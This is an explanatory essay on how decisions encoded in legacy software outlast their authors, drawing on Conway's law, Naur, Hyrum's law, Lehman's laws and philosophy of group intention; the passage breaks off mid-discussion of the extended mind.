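# How Software Keeps an Organization's Decisions in Force After Its Authors Leave

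## What it means for a decision to be held in code

Government agencies, banks, insurers and hospitals use software to make large numbers of routine decisions, such as who receives a payment, which claims go to a human reviewer and what fee is due when a form arrives late. Each decision follows from conditions that someone wrote into a program, often many years earlier. An *encoded rule* is a condition, formula, default or limit in a program that determines how the organization treats a case. *AgentModernize* (2026), which describes a system for converting old business software, distinguishes explicit rules from implicit ones. A programmer states an explicit rule in a condition or a comment, while a reader has to infer an implicit rule from default values, error-handling routines or the way one part of a program relies on another.

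These rules last because the software lasts. *Legacy code* is software still in use whose authors have mostly gone and whose users depend on it. Other definitions differ. *Model-Driven Legacy System Modernization at Scale* (2026) finds no definitive criterion, only a general sense that legacy systems are long-standing, critical to the business and closely tied to the organization around them. One of the older definitions in *Challenges in migrating legacy software systems to the cloud an empirical study* (2020) describes large, vital systems that "we don't know how to cope with". Organizations tend to retire software that is no longer worth keeping, so most code that survives long enough to become legacy code works. Meanwhile *turnover*, the replacement of an organization's members over time, removes the people who wrote the code and the people who told them what to write.

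### A memo and a program

Suppose a welfare office pays an allowance to anyone whose monthly income is below 1,000. Thirty years ago, the office could have put this rule in a memo to its clerks. A memo has an effect only if a clerk reads or remembers it. If an applicant earned 1,004 last month because of one extra shift, the clerk can ask a supervisor whether the office really wants to turn this person away. A new clerk can ask where the figure came from.

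The office instead had a programmer write something like this:

`if income < 1000 then pay allowance`

That line runs on every application without anyone having to read it again, and it would keep running if everyone who had ever seen it left. Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, a legal study of software as a means of governing conduct, traces the difference to two properties. Software is automated, meaning that it needs no further human action once the programmer has finished. It is also immediate, meaning that it allows or blocks something on the spot, whereas a court would step in afterwards. So no person has to consider the result before it takes effect, and the only facts that can count are the ones the programmer thought relevant when she wrote the program. The form has no field for the extra shift, so the shift cannot affect the result. If the programmer later thinks the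 refusal was wrong, she can change the rule only for future cases.

That description best fits a fully automatic system. Many offices keep a person who can formally overrule the program. In *Technological Due Process*, a legal analysis of automated government decisions, Citron doubts that this helps much, because hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. If the person never overrules the program, the applicant is in much the same position as if the program decided alone.

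### The choices inside one line

Before even one line of code can apply the rule "pay the allowance if monthly income is below 1,000", someone has to settle several questions that the rule leaves open, and each answer changes the result for some applicants.

| What the programmer has to settle | One version | Another version | An applicant who gets a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the limit itself qualifies | below 1,000 | 1,000 or below | income of exactly 1,000 |
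| How to round | drop the decimals | round to the nearest whole number | income of 999.60 |
| How to turn weekly pay into monthly | multiply by 4 | multiply by 52 and divide by 12 | 240 a week, which becomes 960 or 1,040 |
| What a blank income box means | no income, so pay | missing answer, so refuse | anyone who skipped the box |

The blank box is the most troublesome of these. A programmer may never have considered it. In many older programs, a number field starts at zero unless something fills it, and zero is below 1,000, so an applicant who skips the question gets the allowance. A different programming language or way of setting up fields would produce a refusal. Either way, the office now has a policy on unanswered questions that people there may never have discussed. This is an implicit rule, as *AgentModernize* uses the term, and searching the code for the number 1,000 will not find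 it.

Inflation also lowers the limit in real terms. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, after thirty years they stand at 1.025³⁰, or about 2.1 times their old level. The limit of 1,000 in the program then buys what about 477 bought when the programmer typed it. To keep the original limit in real terms, the office would have had to raise the figure to roughly 2,098. Someone who earned 600 in the first year was well under the limit. If her pay only kept up with prices, it passed 1,000 at the twenty-first yearly rise, and she lost the allowance without becoming any better off.

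When inflation erodes a monetary limit fixed in code, the policy changes without any change to the code. This may be an oversight, but some organizations let a limit erode deliberately because it saves money and attracts less attention than a cut. The code would be the same whether an office chose this or forgot about inflation.

Replacing one number with another would take a few seconds. Grimmelmann calls software "plastic" because a programmer can write almost any rule that she can state precisely. It is harder to know what to edit and what else will break. Sommerville (2008), in *Increasing costs of legacy system maintenance*, lists what a newcomer to an old system is likely to meet: parts written by different teams in different styles, languages that few people still know, outdated documentation, and a structure muddled by years of patches. The 1,000 might also appear in the program that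 prints refusal letters and in the one that prepares the yearly budget. Changing it in only one place would leave the office paying people while sending them letters saying that they do not qualify.

### Four ways a rule gets into a program

An old rule sometimes reflects *organizational intent*, a goal or policy that an organization adopted through its own procedures, as distinct from what any one member wanted. It is easy to assume that every old rule does, but the figure of 1,000 could have ended up in the program in at least four ways.

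- **An adopted policy.** The governing board debated the limit, voted for 1,000 and sent the programmer the minutes.
- **A programmer's interpretation.** The board voted to help people "on low incomes". The programmer needed a number and took 1,000 from a leaflet about another scheme.
- **A workaround for a technical limit.** The board voted for 1,200. The office's files, which came from a still older system, had room for only three digits of income, so the programmer turned away everything above 999.
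- **An accident.** The programmer typed 1,000 as a round figure for testing, meant to put in the real one before launch, and forgot.

Only the adopted policy is plainly organizational intent. The line of code is identical in all four cases.

Interpretation is probably a larger category than it sounds, because programmers can hardly avoid it. Citron argues that translating policy into code distorts it more than translating it into another human language would, because programming languages have a smaller vocabulary and programmers seldom know the policy area well, have their own biases, and prefer yes-or-no questions. Her example is a rule in the American food stamp programme that limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of benefits, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. She suggests that a programmer might be tempted to encode the three-month limit and leave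 out the exceptions. She doesn't report a case of this, but she does report wrongly translated rules in Colorado's benefit system.

Grimmelmann thinks almost every program makes some decisions that its creator did not expect, intend or understand. He gives an example from the programming language C, where "x == y" tests whether two values are equal, while "x = y" makes them equal, and programmers have created many security holes by typing one instead of the other.

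The four routes can also combine in a single line of code. The board may have chosen 1,000, while the programmer chose "below" over "at or below" out of habit and the treatment of a blank box came from how the programming language sets up its fields. In that case, only the choice of 1,000 expresses the office's intention, so the question of intention has to be asked about each part of the line separately. An accident can also become policy later if the board reviews the rule and votes to keep it. Whether thirty years without an objection also makes it policy depends on what it takes for a group to intend something, which is a philosophical question.

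Programmers run into this problem with code much younger than thirty years. In *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code*, LaToza and Myers asked 179 professional developers at Microsoft which hard questions about code they had recently had, and sorted the replies into 21 categories. The largest category, with 42 reports, was rationale. Fourteen of those reports were about why the code was done this way, fifteen were about why it was not done some other way, and nine were about whether it was "intentional, accidental, or a hack", which nearly matches the origins listed above. The developers all worked for one company and answered from memory, and LaToza and Myers warn that the counts do not measure how often a question comes up. Still, the replies show that professional developers can read code and be unable to tell whether it was intentional.

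### Three things an organization can forget

"Nobody knows about that rule any more" can mean three things. People may no longer know that the rule exists. They may know it exists but not what it does in a given case. Or they may know what it does but not why anyone chose it. That reason is the rule's *rationale*, and the program itself usually does not contain it.

These losses can happen at different times. In the welfare office, the official who proposed 1,000 might retire in the third year, leaving no one who knows the reason for that figure. In the twelfth year, the last programmer who knew about blank boxes leaves. The staff still know the income limit, but none of them can predict what happens to an incomplete form. In the twenty-fifth year, the office moves to a new screen that displays only "eligible" or "not eligible", and after a few more departures the staff no longer know that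 the allowance has an income test. Another office might lose the same knowledge in the opposite order, so that no one can explain what the program does even though the preamble of a law still states the allowance's purpose.

Recent writing on software names two of the three losses. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) uses "cognitive debt" for the state in which nobody on a team can confidently explain how a system works or predict what a change will do, and "intent debt" for the lack of clearly stated goals, constraints and rationale. An earlier article, *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026), locates cognitive debt in people and intent debt in documents that are incomplete or were never written. The scheme has no separate term for not knowing that a rule exists, a familiar hazard of old systems. Sheffield Hallam University's teaching page *What is a legacy system?*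 warns that critical business rules may be deep in the code, neither visible nor documented.

The three also differ in how well an organization can recover from them. Someone who suspects that an income test exists can read the program to find out what it does. Sommerville notes that the readable source code is sometimes lost, leaving only the version that the machine runs, but even then a patient tester can submit applications with incomes of 999, 1,000 and 1,001 and compare the results. These methods don't reveal the reason for the test. Storey advises recording intent when the decision is made, because recovering it later is difficult and sometimes impossible.

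A missing reason becomes a problem when the office wants to change something. Suppose it decides to update the limit of 1,000. If the board chose that figure because it covered a single adult's rent and food, the limit should rise with prices, to about 2,098. If the board meant a fixed share of the average wage, and wages rose by 3.5% a year, it should be about 2,807. If 1,000 was what the budget allowed that year, neither calculation is relevant. The program would be the same in all three cases, so the office can't use it to work out the board's reason.

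In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that what programmers really build is a "theory" in their own heads, which lets them explain why each part of a program is as it is and how it relates to the world outside. In his terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death shows only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. An encoded rule could therefore produce correct-looking output for decades before anyone notices that nobody understands it.

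During those decades, an organization can also let its documentation go stale. *A Survey of Reverse Engineering and Program Comprehension*, which covers methods for working out what existing programs do, describes organizations that then come to depend on the software for answers to basic questions, until the system is in effect their "oracle". Once the welfare office looks up its income limit in the program, it has nothing left to check the program against, and an accidental limit from thirty years ago becomes the official one.

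### The question, with and without AI

Since the start of business computing, it has been unclear when old code reflects an organization's intention and when it reflects only an accident that nobody has had occasion to notice. Much new code now comes from AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Groups of agents share programs, stored procedures and written instructions, some of which stay in use after the agents that wrote them have stopped running. It is an open question whether these shared tools will fix goals in place as opaquely and durably as older code has.

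A request to "pay the allowance if income is below 1,000" doesn't tell an agent or a programmer what to do when the income box is blank. Storey observes that present systems accept such incomplete instructions and fill in the gaps with something plausible. The reason for a choice may also be lost sooner when an agent writes the code. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by software practitioners, about the loss of understanding in AI-assisted work. One practitioner writes that the code remains after its justification is lost. Another points out that a departing engineer leaves traces in notes, messages and colleagues' memories, whereas the knowledge in an AI coding session is gone when the session ends.

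A team may lose the reasons for its decisions even without turnover. Storey describes a student team that was building software quickly and came to a standstill in week eight of a course because no member could explain why they had made certain design decisions, though everyone who had made them was still on the team.

This evidence is testimony, though, not measurement. Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately give no frequencies, and many of their sources were reacting to a single blog post by Storey. One could also argue the opposite, since an agent's session can leave a complete transcript, which is more than most retired officials leave. Some practitioners in the review already extract decisions from such records. Asking a model afterwards is a poorer substitute because, as one practitioner warns, it may generate a false reason that sounds confident.

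The evidence on both halves is of very different kinds. Theoretical work proposes mechanisms by which code could outlast its reasons, and philosophical work gives accounts of what it would mean for a group to have intended a rule. Controlled experiments can compare the programs that several programmers write from the same legal text, though only on small tasks. Statistics on large collections of code can measure how long lines survive, but a line can survive without anyone wanting it. Case reports trace a rule all the way to the people it affected. They are biased, however, because investigators usually examine a system after it has done visible harm, so the reports tend to miss rules that went wrong unnoticed. Reconstruction studies try to recover rules and reasons directly from old code. Research on AI-written code and on groups of agents is the newest, and it covers months, while the allowance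 example covers thirty years.

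## Theory: why software copies its makers' organization and outlasts their reasons

The income test in the welfare office would have been one part of a larger system. One program would have taken in applications, another would have decided who was eligible and a third would have sent out the money, and different groups would probably have built them. In 1967 the computer scientist Melvin Conway submitted a paper to the *Harvard Business Review* on how dividing work this way affects the result. By his account, the journal rejected it because he had not proved his thesis. The computer industry magazine *Datamation* published it in April 1968 as *How Do Committees Invent?* The thesis, which programmers now call Conway's law, is that any organization that designs a system will produce a design whose structure copies the organization's communication structure.

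### From a division of work to the shape of a system

Conway argues that before design begins, the people in charge need a rough idea of the system's boundaries and parts so that they can divide the work. They then give each part to a group. Two parts that have to work together need an *interface*, an agreed way of passing data or requests between them. For example, if the eligibility program is to read the file that the applications program writes, the two groups have to agree on the order of the fields in that file. So wherever two parts have an interface, the groups that designed them must have communicated.

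nLab's *Conway's law*, an entry in an online mathematics reference, restates the argument in terms of graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. In the graph of the system, each point is a part and each line is an interface. In the graph of the organization, each point is a designer or a group, and each line means that two of them communicate. Let f be the function that assigns every part to the group that designed it. Then, for any two parts a and b:

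if a and b share an interface, either f(a) = f(b) or f(a) and f(b) communicate.

A mapping that preserves lines in this way is a *homomorphism*. The implication runs only from connected parts to communicating groups. Two groups may talk every day and still build unrelated parts, and a person who builds everything alone satisfies the condition with any design. The derivation therefore supports a weaker claim than that software "copies" its makers' organization.

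Whether Conway's law can be tested also depends on what counts as communication. nLab's version of the argument includes indirect contact through forwarded messages or documentation. Under that definition, a programmer who reads a stranger's manual has communicated with the stranger, and hardly any working system could violate the law. The law is more interesting if communication means that the groups actually talk to each other, because then it could turn out to be false.

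In Conway's best-known example, eight people had to produce two compilers, programs that translate a programmer's code into instructions for a machine. Five people worked on the first compiler, which ran in five phases, and three worked on the second, which ran in three. This is thin evidence, because the harder compiler may have needed both more people and more phases, and the homomorphism between system and organization would still have held if one member of the larger team had written two phases. The example illustrates a further idea, that managers tend to divide a job into as many pieces as they have people.

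An organization chart removes many of the possible communication paths between people. Eight people have 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible paths between them. If they are split into a team of five and a team of three, the teams have ten and three internal paths. A single coordinator on each side to handle contact between the teams adds one more, for a total of 14, half the original number. If the eight are instead one manager and seven subordinates who deal only with the manager, seven paths remain. A hundred people have 4,950 possible paths, and no organization keeps more than a small fraction of them open.

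Conway concluded that organizing a team already rules out some designs. Colyer, in *How Do Committees Invent? and Ironies of Automation*, quotes his explanation that a team cannot effectively pursue certain alternatives "because the necessary communication paths do not exist". Suppose the welfare office has an applications group, an eligibility group and a payments group, each with one program to write. The eligibility group talks to both of the others, but they never talk to each other. Three programs have three possible interfaces, each of which can be present or absent, so there are eight possible designs. Four of them link applications to payments, so the team's structure rules out half of the designs before anyone writes any code. One of those four designs might have warned the clerk at the front desk that an applicant's last payment had bounced.

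Conway recommended flexible organizations, whose groups can start talking when the design needs to change, because the first design is almost never the best one. But a later reorganization does not automatically change the software. Verraes (2022) argues in *Conway’s Law Doesn’t Apply to Rigid Designs* that companies often rearrange their teams to get a different system and find that a rigid system stays as it was. Bennett and Rajlich, in *Software Maintenance and Evolution*, mention a program that changed substantially over twenty years but kept the architecture of its first version. An old system may therefore reflect an organizational structure that no current employee remembers.

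Conway's law could explain why the same income limit appears separately in the eligibility, letters and budget programs, if three groups each needed it and had no shared place to keep it. It could also explain why an eligibility test ignores a relevant fact about an applicant, since the group that held the fact may never have agreed to pass it on. The law concerns structure, so it cannot explain why the limit was 1,000.

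### What programmers know beyond the text

Naur thought that programmers who inherit a system cannot work out everything its makers knew by reading the code. He called this knowledge a "theory", a notion he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, a person has a theory of an activity if she can do it and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with such a theory, Naur held, knows more than the program's text and documentation contain. She can explain each part of the program, say which features of the world it leaves out because someone judged them irrelevant, and see which existing part a requested change resembles.

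Naur put most weight on this sense of resemblance. Suppose the welfare office decides to admit seasonal workers, who earn nothing for half the year. A programmer could treat them like people on weekly pay, whose earnings the program already converts to a monthly figure, or she could treat a month without earnings like a blank income box. Both changes would run, but only someone who knows what the conversion and the blank box were for can tell which fits. Naur thought that no list of criteria could replace this judgement, just as no such list allows someone to recognize a face or a tune.

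He supported this with two cases that he or people he knew had experienced. In one, a group that had written a successful compiler helped a second group extend it for a slightly larger language and another computer. The second group had the full program text and extensive notes on the design, and could consult the first group. It still proposed several major additions that ignored facilities already in the compiler and would have destroyed its simplicity. Each time, the first group spotted the problem at once and suggested a simple alternative. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. About ten years later, a member of the first group learned that the old structure was still visible under additions that had made it useless.

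The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who had worked on it since the design stage diagnosed faults from memory and the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help. Programmers at the sites where it ran had documentation and training but regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily.

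Both cases show that the documentation failed to convey what the authors knew, but not that writing it down was impossible. The compiler's documentation discussed the neglected facilities at length, so the second group had the facts but didn't see where they applied. Naur would expect this, but it could also have happened because the group read a long document in a hurry.

Others have been more hopeful about text. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) contrasts Naur with the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who held that good prose conveys a program's theory very effectively and built tools for writing code and its explanation together. In *Knowledge as Code*, Monperrus (2026) ranks code above speech, ordinary writing and language models as a medium for knowledge, partly because a machine can check the knowledge in code by running it. For example, he describes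 a program that calculates radiation doses from the measured output of a treatment machine. A test measures the beam again and fails if the machine has drifted.

This works because the machine's output can be measured. The welfare office has no way to measure whether 1,000 is still the right limit. An automatic test of the rule would check that the program refuses an applicant who earns 1,001, and it would still pass after inflation had halved the limit's value. Monperrus accepts that a machine cannot execute goals, values or the reasons behind a choice. Programmers can record these in comments next to the code, but no test will detect that a comment has become false. He and Naur are therefore closer than they first appear on the rationale of an encoded rule.

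### Programs that run for decades without their team

Many programs have kept running long after their teams left, as Naur allowed. Old programs that strangers successfully change are harder to reconcile with his view. For example, people who never met a payroll program's authors may update its tax rates every year.

Some of these changes need no theory because the original programmers prepared for them. If they put the tax rates in a separate table, their successors only have to find the table. Naur warned that this kind of flexibility covers only the changes someone foresaw and paid for. Bennett and Rajlich replace Naur's life and death of a program with a series of stages. During "evolution", a team that understands the program can make large changes without damaging its structure. Once the team's knowledge or the structure is gone, the program enters "servicing", in which programmers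 can make only small repairs and patches. After that, the owner stops repairing it and eventually switches it off. In this model, much legacy code would be in servicing, where it can stay for a long time and look well maintained.

In 2000, Bennett and Rajlich knew of no real project that had returned from servicing to evolution, and they called the move into servicing irreversible for practical purposes. A single well-documented return would refute the strict version of that claim. Naur's version is harder to refute. He said that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from documentation alone, but added that a new team will nearly always have some knowledge of what the old one thought. A defender can therefore attribute any successful revival to that knowledge.

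Naur also warned that a rebuilt theory may differ from the original. For example, new programmers in the welfare office might settle on the wrong reason for the figure of 1,000 and base later changes to the limit on it. The program would be alive again in Naur's sense, because its team could explain and change it, but their explanation would differ from the board's.

### How accidents acquire users

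A program becomes hard to change when people lose knowledge of how it works. Even when somebody understands it perfectly, changing it is risky because other people and programs rely on it. If an API, the set of functions that one piece of software offers to others, has enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of the system, whatever its documentation promises. That includes its speed, the order in which it lists results, and its mistakes. Programmers call this Hyrum's law, after Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google who saw trivial changes to shared code cause failures in distant systems.

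Simple arithmetic makes the law plausible. Suppose each user independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of relying on a particular quirk. The chance that at least one of n users relies on it is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% for a hundred users, 63% for a thousand, and above 99.99% for ten thousand. Even among ten thousand users, only about ten are likely to rely on the quirk, and the system's maintainers usually can't tell which ones.

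Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* explains why Excel keeps an error from an older spreadsheet program, Lotus 1-2-3. Lotus treated 1900 as a leap year, which it wasn't, because this made leap years easier to handle. Microsoft copied the error into Excel so that users could move their worksheets between the two programs. Both programs store dates as a running count of days, so the count includes a 29 February 1900 that never happened, and the number for every later date is one too high. Correcting this would shift almost all dates in existing worksheets by a day, change the results of some formulas and break compatibility with other programs. The error also makes Excel give the wrong day of the week for dates before March 1900, but few people use those dates.

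Microsoft knows about the error, where it came from and what a correction would involve, and keeps it anyway. So a mistake can last even when no knowledge of it has been lost, as long as enough other things depend on it. Lotus adopted the false leap year as a convenient shortcut, and Microsoft turned it into a policy by deliberately keeping it.

In the welfare office, people could come to rely on the treatment of the blank income box in the same way. The eligibility program stores a blank as zero. Years later, someone in another department who needs a count of incomplete forms writes a monthly report that counts the zeros. If a programmer then corrects the treatment of blanks, the report will show no incomplete forms. Both departments have acted reasonably, but no document records that the report depends on how the eligibility program stores blanks.

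Research on shared software libraries gives some reason not to exaggerate the danger. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a literature review, finds that most programs that use a library either do not use the parts that changed or do not move to the new version. This is compatible with Hyrum's law, which requires only that a change affect somebody. Programs that stay on the old version also keep old code in use.

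But the failures that do occur can be hard to see. The same review reports that changing one default setting in a Python library for data analysis can substantially alter a statistical model's accuracy without producing an error message. *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025) gives a smaller example. A library function used to return a separate copy of a list. After a seemingly harmless revision, it returned a fixed-length list tied to the library's own data, so changing either one changed the other. A program that added items to its copy would now fail, and one that altered existing items would corrupt the library's data.

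### Change around the old rule

Lehman, in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, sets out eight regularities that he developed over about twenty years, beginning with a study of IBM's OS/360 operating system. They apply to software that does a job in the real world, as opposed to software that solves a purely formal problem. Four of them bear directly on old rules:

- **Continuing change.** People must keep adapting a program that is in use, or it becomes steadily less satisfactory.
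- **Increasing complexity.** As people change a program, its complexity grows unless they work to reduce it.
- **Continuing growth.** Owners must keep adding functions to keep users satisfied.
- **Declining quality.** Users will find a program worse over time unless its owners rigorously adapt it to changing surroundings.

The remaining four concern the organization doing the work. Lehman regarded it as a feedback system with a fairly constant rate of output and a limit on how much change its members can absorb in one release.

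The law of declining quality rests on an argument about assumptions. A finite program cannot account for every detail of the world, so its developers have to assume that most things do not matter or will not change. They build many of these assumptions into the code without stating them. As the world changes, partly because of the program itself, a growing share of the assumptions becomes false. Nobody can predict what will happen when the program relies on a false one.

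The law of continuing change is compatible with rules that stay the same for thirty years, because a program can grow every year without anyone changing its oldest conditions. Parnas observes in *Software Aging* that the easiest way to add a feature is to add new code, because modifying existing code requires an understanding that people often lack. If the welfare office wants to treat seasonal workers differently, for example, the cautious programmer leaves `if income < 1000` alone and puts a special case in front of it.

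Parnas called changes by people who do not understand the original design "ignorant surgery". After such a change, a reader has to know both the original design and the exceptions to it. Eventually neither the original designers nor the people who changed the program understand it. The people making changes also tend to skip the documentation for lack of time, which makes the next change harder. Parnas notes that early observers of the industry recorded cases in which each correction introduced more than one new error on average, at which point the sensible course is to stop repairing the program. He had heard of products with more than 2,000 known errors that nobody had fixed.

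The evidence for Lehman's laws is weaker than the word "law" suggests. He had looked at about five systems, with some twenty data points for the best of them, and admitted that he chose the word partly on a strong intuition. *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025) points out that he worked mainly on privately owned, centrally managed projects. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016) concludes from later studies that complexity does not always increase. That doesn't disprove his law about complexity, which exempts programs whose owners work to keep them simple. To test the law, researchers would have to measure that work separately, because otherwise any counterexample could be explained as a well-kept program.

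### Why people leave unexplained code alone

Suppose the welfare office discovers that it pays 5,000 a year to people who do not qualify because its software treats blank boxes as zeros. A programmer can fix this with one line of code, but someone must first find out what else relies on the zeros, and even then the change may stop payments for everyone. If B is the yearly saving, C the cost of investigating, p the chance of a breakdown and L the loss it would cause, the correction pays for itself after (C + pL) / B years.

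| | Someone who knows the system is still there | Everyone who knew it has left |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of investigating (C) | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Chance of a breakdown (p) | 0.5% | 5% |
| Loss in a breakdown (L) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected cost of the change (C + pL) | 6,000 | 70,000 |
| Years until it pays for itself | 1.2 | 14 |

The figures are invented, but the direction of the effect is real. Both columns have the same rule, mistake and yearly saving. Turnover alone turns an obvious correction into one that a manager with an annual budget will put off. She can have good reasons to put it off every year, and after thirty years the office will have lost 150,000.

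If the program had refused people with blank boxes, the applicants would have borne the loss and the office would have saved money by its mistake. B would then be zero or negative for the office, which would have no financial reason to act, however well it understood the program. Removing an encoded rule that harms outsiders requires a complaint, a court or a conscientious official.

Leaving code alone also makes it harder to change later. Naur compared learning a program to learning an instrument, since newcomers have to work on it under the guidance of people who already know it. If nobody touches the income test for ten years, no newcomer learns it that way. Meanwhile other programs can come to rely on its behaviour, and programmers who need something different build around it. Bennett and Rajlich describe part of this cycle as positive feedback, in which a muddled structure takes more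 knowledge to change safely, and changes made without that knowledge muddle it further. They report that this feedback often starts when key staff leave. By Conway's argument, changing an interface also requires a new agreement between the groups on either side of it, and after a few reorganizations one of those groups may no longer exist.

In *Laws of Software Evolution*, Rickard quotes Lehman's earlier view that change or decay continues until people judge it cheaper to replace the system. Naur also favoured replacement. He thought a new team would do better to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh, at no greater cost. The main objection to that advice is Hyrum's law. A fresh solution would follow the stated requirements but drop accidental behaviour, including behaviour that other programs depend on. The team can avoid this only by copying behaviour it does not understand,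 which carries the unexplained rules into the new system.

### What would count against the theory

Conway's law predicts that interfaces between parts whose designers never communicated will be rare or will work badly. If they were as common and as reliable as other interfaces, the law would be wrong. Researchers have tested the general tendency, which they call mirroring, many times; *The Mirroring Hypothesis* alone reviews 102 studies. Applying the law to legacy code requires a more specific test of whether old parts of a system match the organization that built them better than the one that now runs it.

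One could test Naur's argument by giving a program and all its documentation to capable programmers who have never spoken to its authors. Both groups would make the same changes, and judges would compare the results without knowing who wrote which. If the newcomers did as well as the authors, still without speaking to them, the theory would not have been confined to the authors' heads. Small programs would be a poor test, because a reader can rebuild the theory of a hundred lines in an afternoon.

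Old code may survive because the people who understood it have left and other programs depend on it, or because its rules still suit the organization. Many old lines would survive under either explanation, but the two differ on what happens once an organization decides that a rule is wrong. If lost knowledge and dependence matter, the correction should take longer where the authors have left and where many other programs use the result, and programmers there should add exceptions more often than they revise the original condition. If organizations correct such rules equally fast in all these circumstances, the second explanation is right.

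The mechanism works the same way however a rule got into the program. A limit the board adopted and a test value a programmer forgot to remove would be equally hard to change if the same things depended on them and their authors had left. On this theory, a rule's long survival is poor evidence that anyone intended it. Survival would be better evidence if accidental rules turned out to disappear much sooner than adopted ones, because that would mean organizations find and remove the accidental ones.

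## Philosophy: whose intention an old program carries

Philosophers who write about groups have asked what would show that an organization intends a rule, if the rule's long survival does not. The case for intention is strongest if the welfare office's board debated the income limit, voted for 1,000 and had a programmer write it into the eligibility program. Thirty years later, every board member from that time has left, and the staff no longer know that the allowance has an income test. The program refuses a woman who earned 1,004. It is natural to say that the office refused her, but less clear that it meant to.

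If the office still intends the limit, a programmer who deletes it is changing policy and needs the board's permission. Otherwise, she is repairing a fault.

### How a group can intend what none of its members wants

In his influential 1979 article *The Corporation as a Moral Person*, the philosopher Peter French argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure with two parts. One is an organization chart, which sets out who holds which position and who has to approve what. The other is a set of rules, usually found in corporate policy, for recognizing when a decision belongs to the corporation and not just to some of its employees. If people in the right positions follow the right steps, and the result fits established policy, the corporation has acted for its own reasons. French imagined three executives of Gulf Oil voting on whether to join a uranium cartel. Whatever private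 reasons they had for their votes, Gulf Oil's reasons would come from its established goals.

Christian List and Philip Pettit set a more demanding standard in their book *Group Agency* (2011). *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarizes the book's starting point as three conditions that are necessary and together sufficient for agency. An agent must have representations of the world, such as beliefs, and motivations, such as desires. It must also be able to process the two so that they guide what it does.

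*Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) uses simple cases to explain what it takes to meet the last condition. A sunflower reliably turns towards the sun, but it is not an agent because it copes with hardly any variation in its circumstances. A robot that stands fallen bottles upright could be one, if it adjusts to the size, shape and position of each bottle. People on a beach who form a chain to rescue a drowning child act together, but nothing about them as a group determines what they would have done if there had been a life raft. A company, church or club, by contrast, has procedures for working out what to do in new situations. To be a group agent, it must be able to update its beliefs and aims in this way even when its members change.

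Pettit adds four elements. Members must knowingly play their parts, even if unwillingly. They must accept some voice as speaking for the group. If that voice isn't a single person's, they must construct it through a procedure. The group can then make commitments. When its voice declares that the group wants something, the declaration makes it so, unlike a journalist's report of what the group wants. The group therefore can't excuse a broken commitment by claiming it was mistaken about its own mind.

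A group's members have to construct its voice because simple majority voting can leave the group with inconsistent views. Pettit shows this with two propositions and their conjunction, and the result is more striking with three propositions. Suppose the welfare office's board has three members, who vote on each part of the income test and then on the whole test.

| | The allowance should depend on income | Last month's income is the right measure | 1,000 is the right limit | The whole rule |
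|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | no | yes | yes | no |
| Member B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Member C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Result | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | no, 3 to 0 |

The board has accepted every part of the rule but unanimously rejected the rule as a whole. In the procedure Pettit describes, members check each vote against the earlier ones and, when they find a conflict, give up one of the votes. If this board gives up its last vote, the office adopts an income test that no member supports.

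An organization can therefore intend something that none of its members wants, even on the day of the vote. At that point members A, B and C at least know that the office has the rule, but thirty years later nobody knows about it.

### An adopted rule that everyone has forgotten

French's account supports the view that the office still intends the limit. People in the right positions adopted it by the right steps, nobody has repealed it, and each refusal puts it into effect. His test does not require anyone to remember the vote. French also considered the objection that a corporation's policies merely reflect what its current directors want. He replied that this need not be so and, in most large corporations, is not entirely true. But his account gives no obvious point at which a neglected policy stops being established. If the office's current handbook promises the allowance to "anyone in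 need", the handbook and the program could each count as its policy.

Pettit's conditions are harder to apply, because they determine whether a group is an agent, not whether a particular rule is among its aims. The welfare office is plainly an agent, since it hires people, sets budgets and responds to new laws. Pettit allows a group's spokesperson to leave decisions to standard routines, provided that the spokesperson oversees them from the background and can step in if problems arise. So a rule may be the group's own even if it runs for years without anyone thinking about it.

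Nobody monitors the forgotten income test, though. When an official reviewed the limit every January, a doubling of prices would have led the office to ask whether 1,000 still made sense. Now that the reviews have stopped, prices can double without anyone reconsidering the limit. The office still adapts to its circumstances, but the income test no longer responds to anything the office learns, and in that respect it is more like the sunflower than the robot.

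### The program as the office's notebook

In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Clark and Chalmers give the best-known argument that a thing outside the head can hold someone's beliefs. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. He wants to visit a museum, so he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga wants to go too, and remembers the address. In a passage quoted in Philosophy Now's *The Notebook*, they reason that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she consulted her memory. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he must also have believed it before he looked.

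If this is right, something written on a page can be someone's belief even while nobody is reading it, which is what a defender of the forgotten rule needs. But not every page qualifies. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* quotes four features of Otto's notebook that Clark and Chalmers thought relevant: he consults it whenever it matters, he can easily get at the information, he accepts the information automatically, and it is there because he endorsed it at some time in the past.

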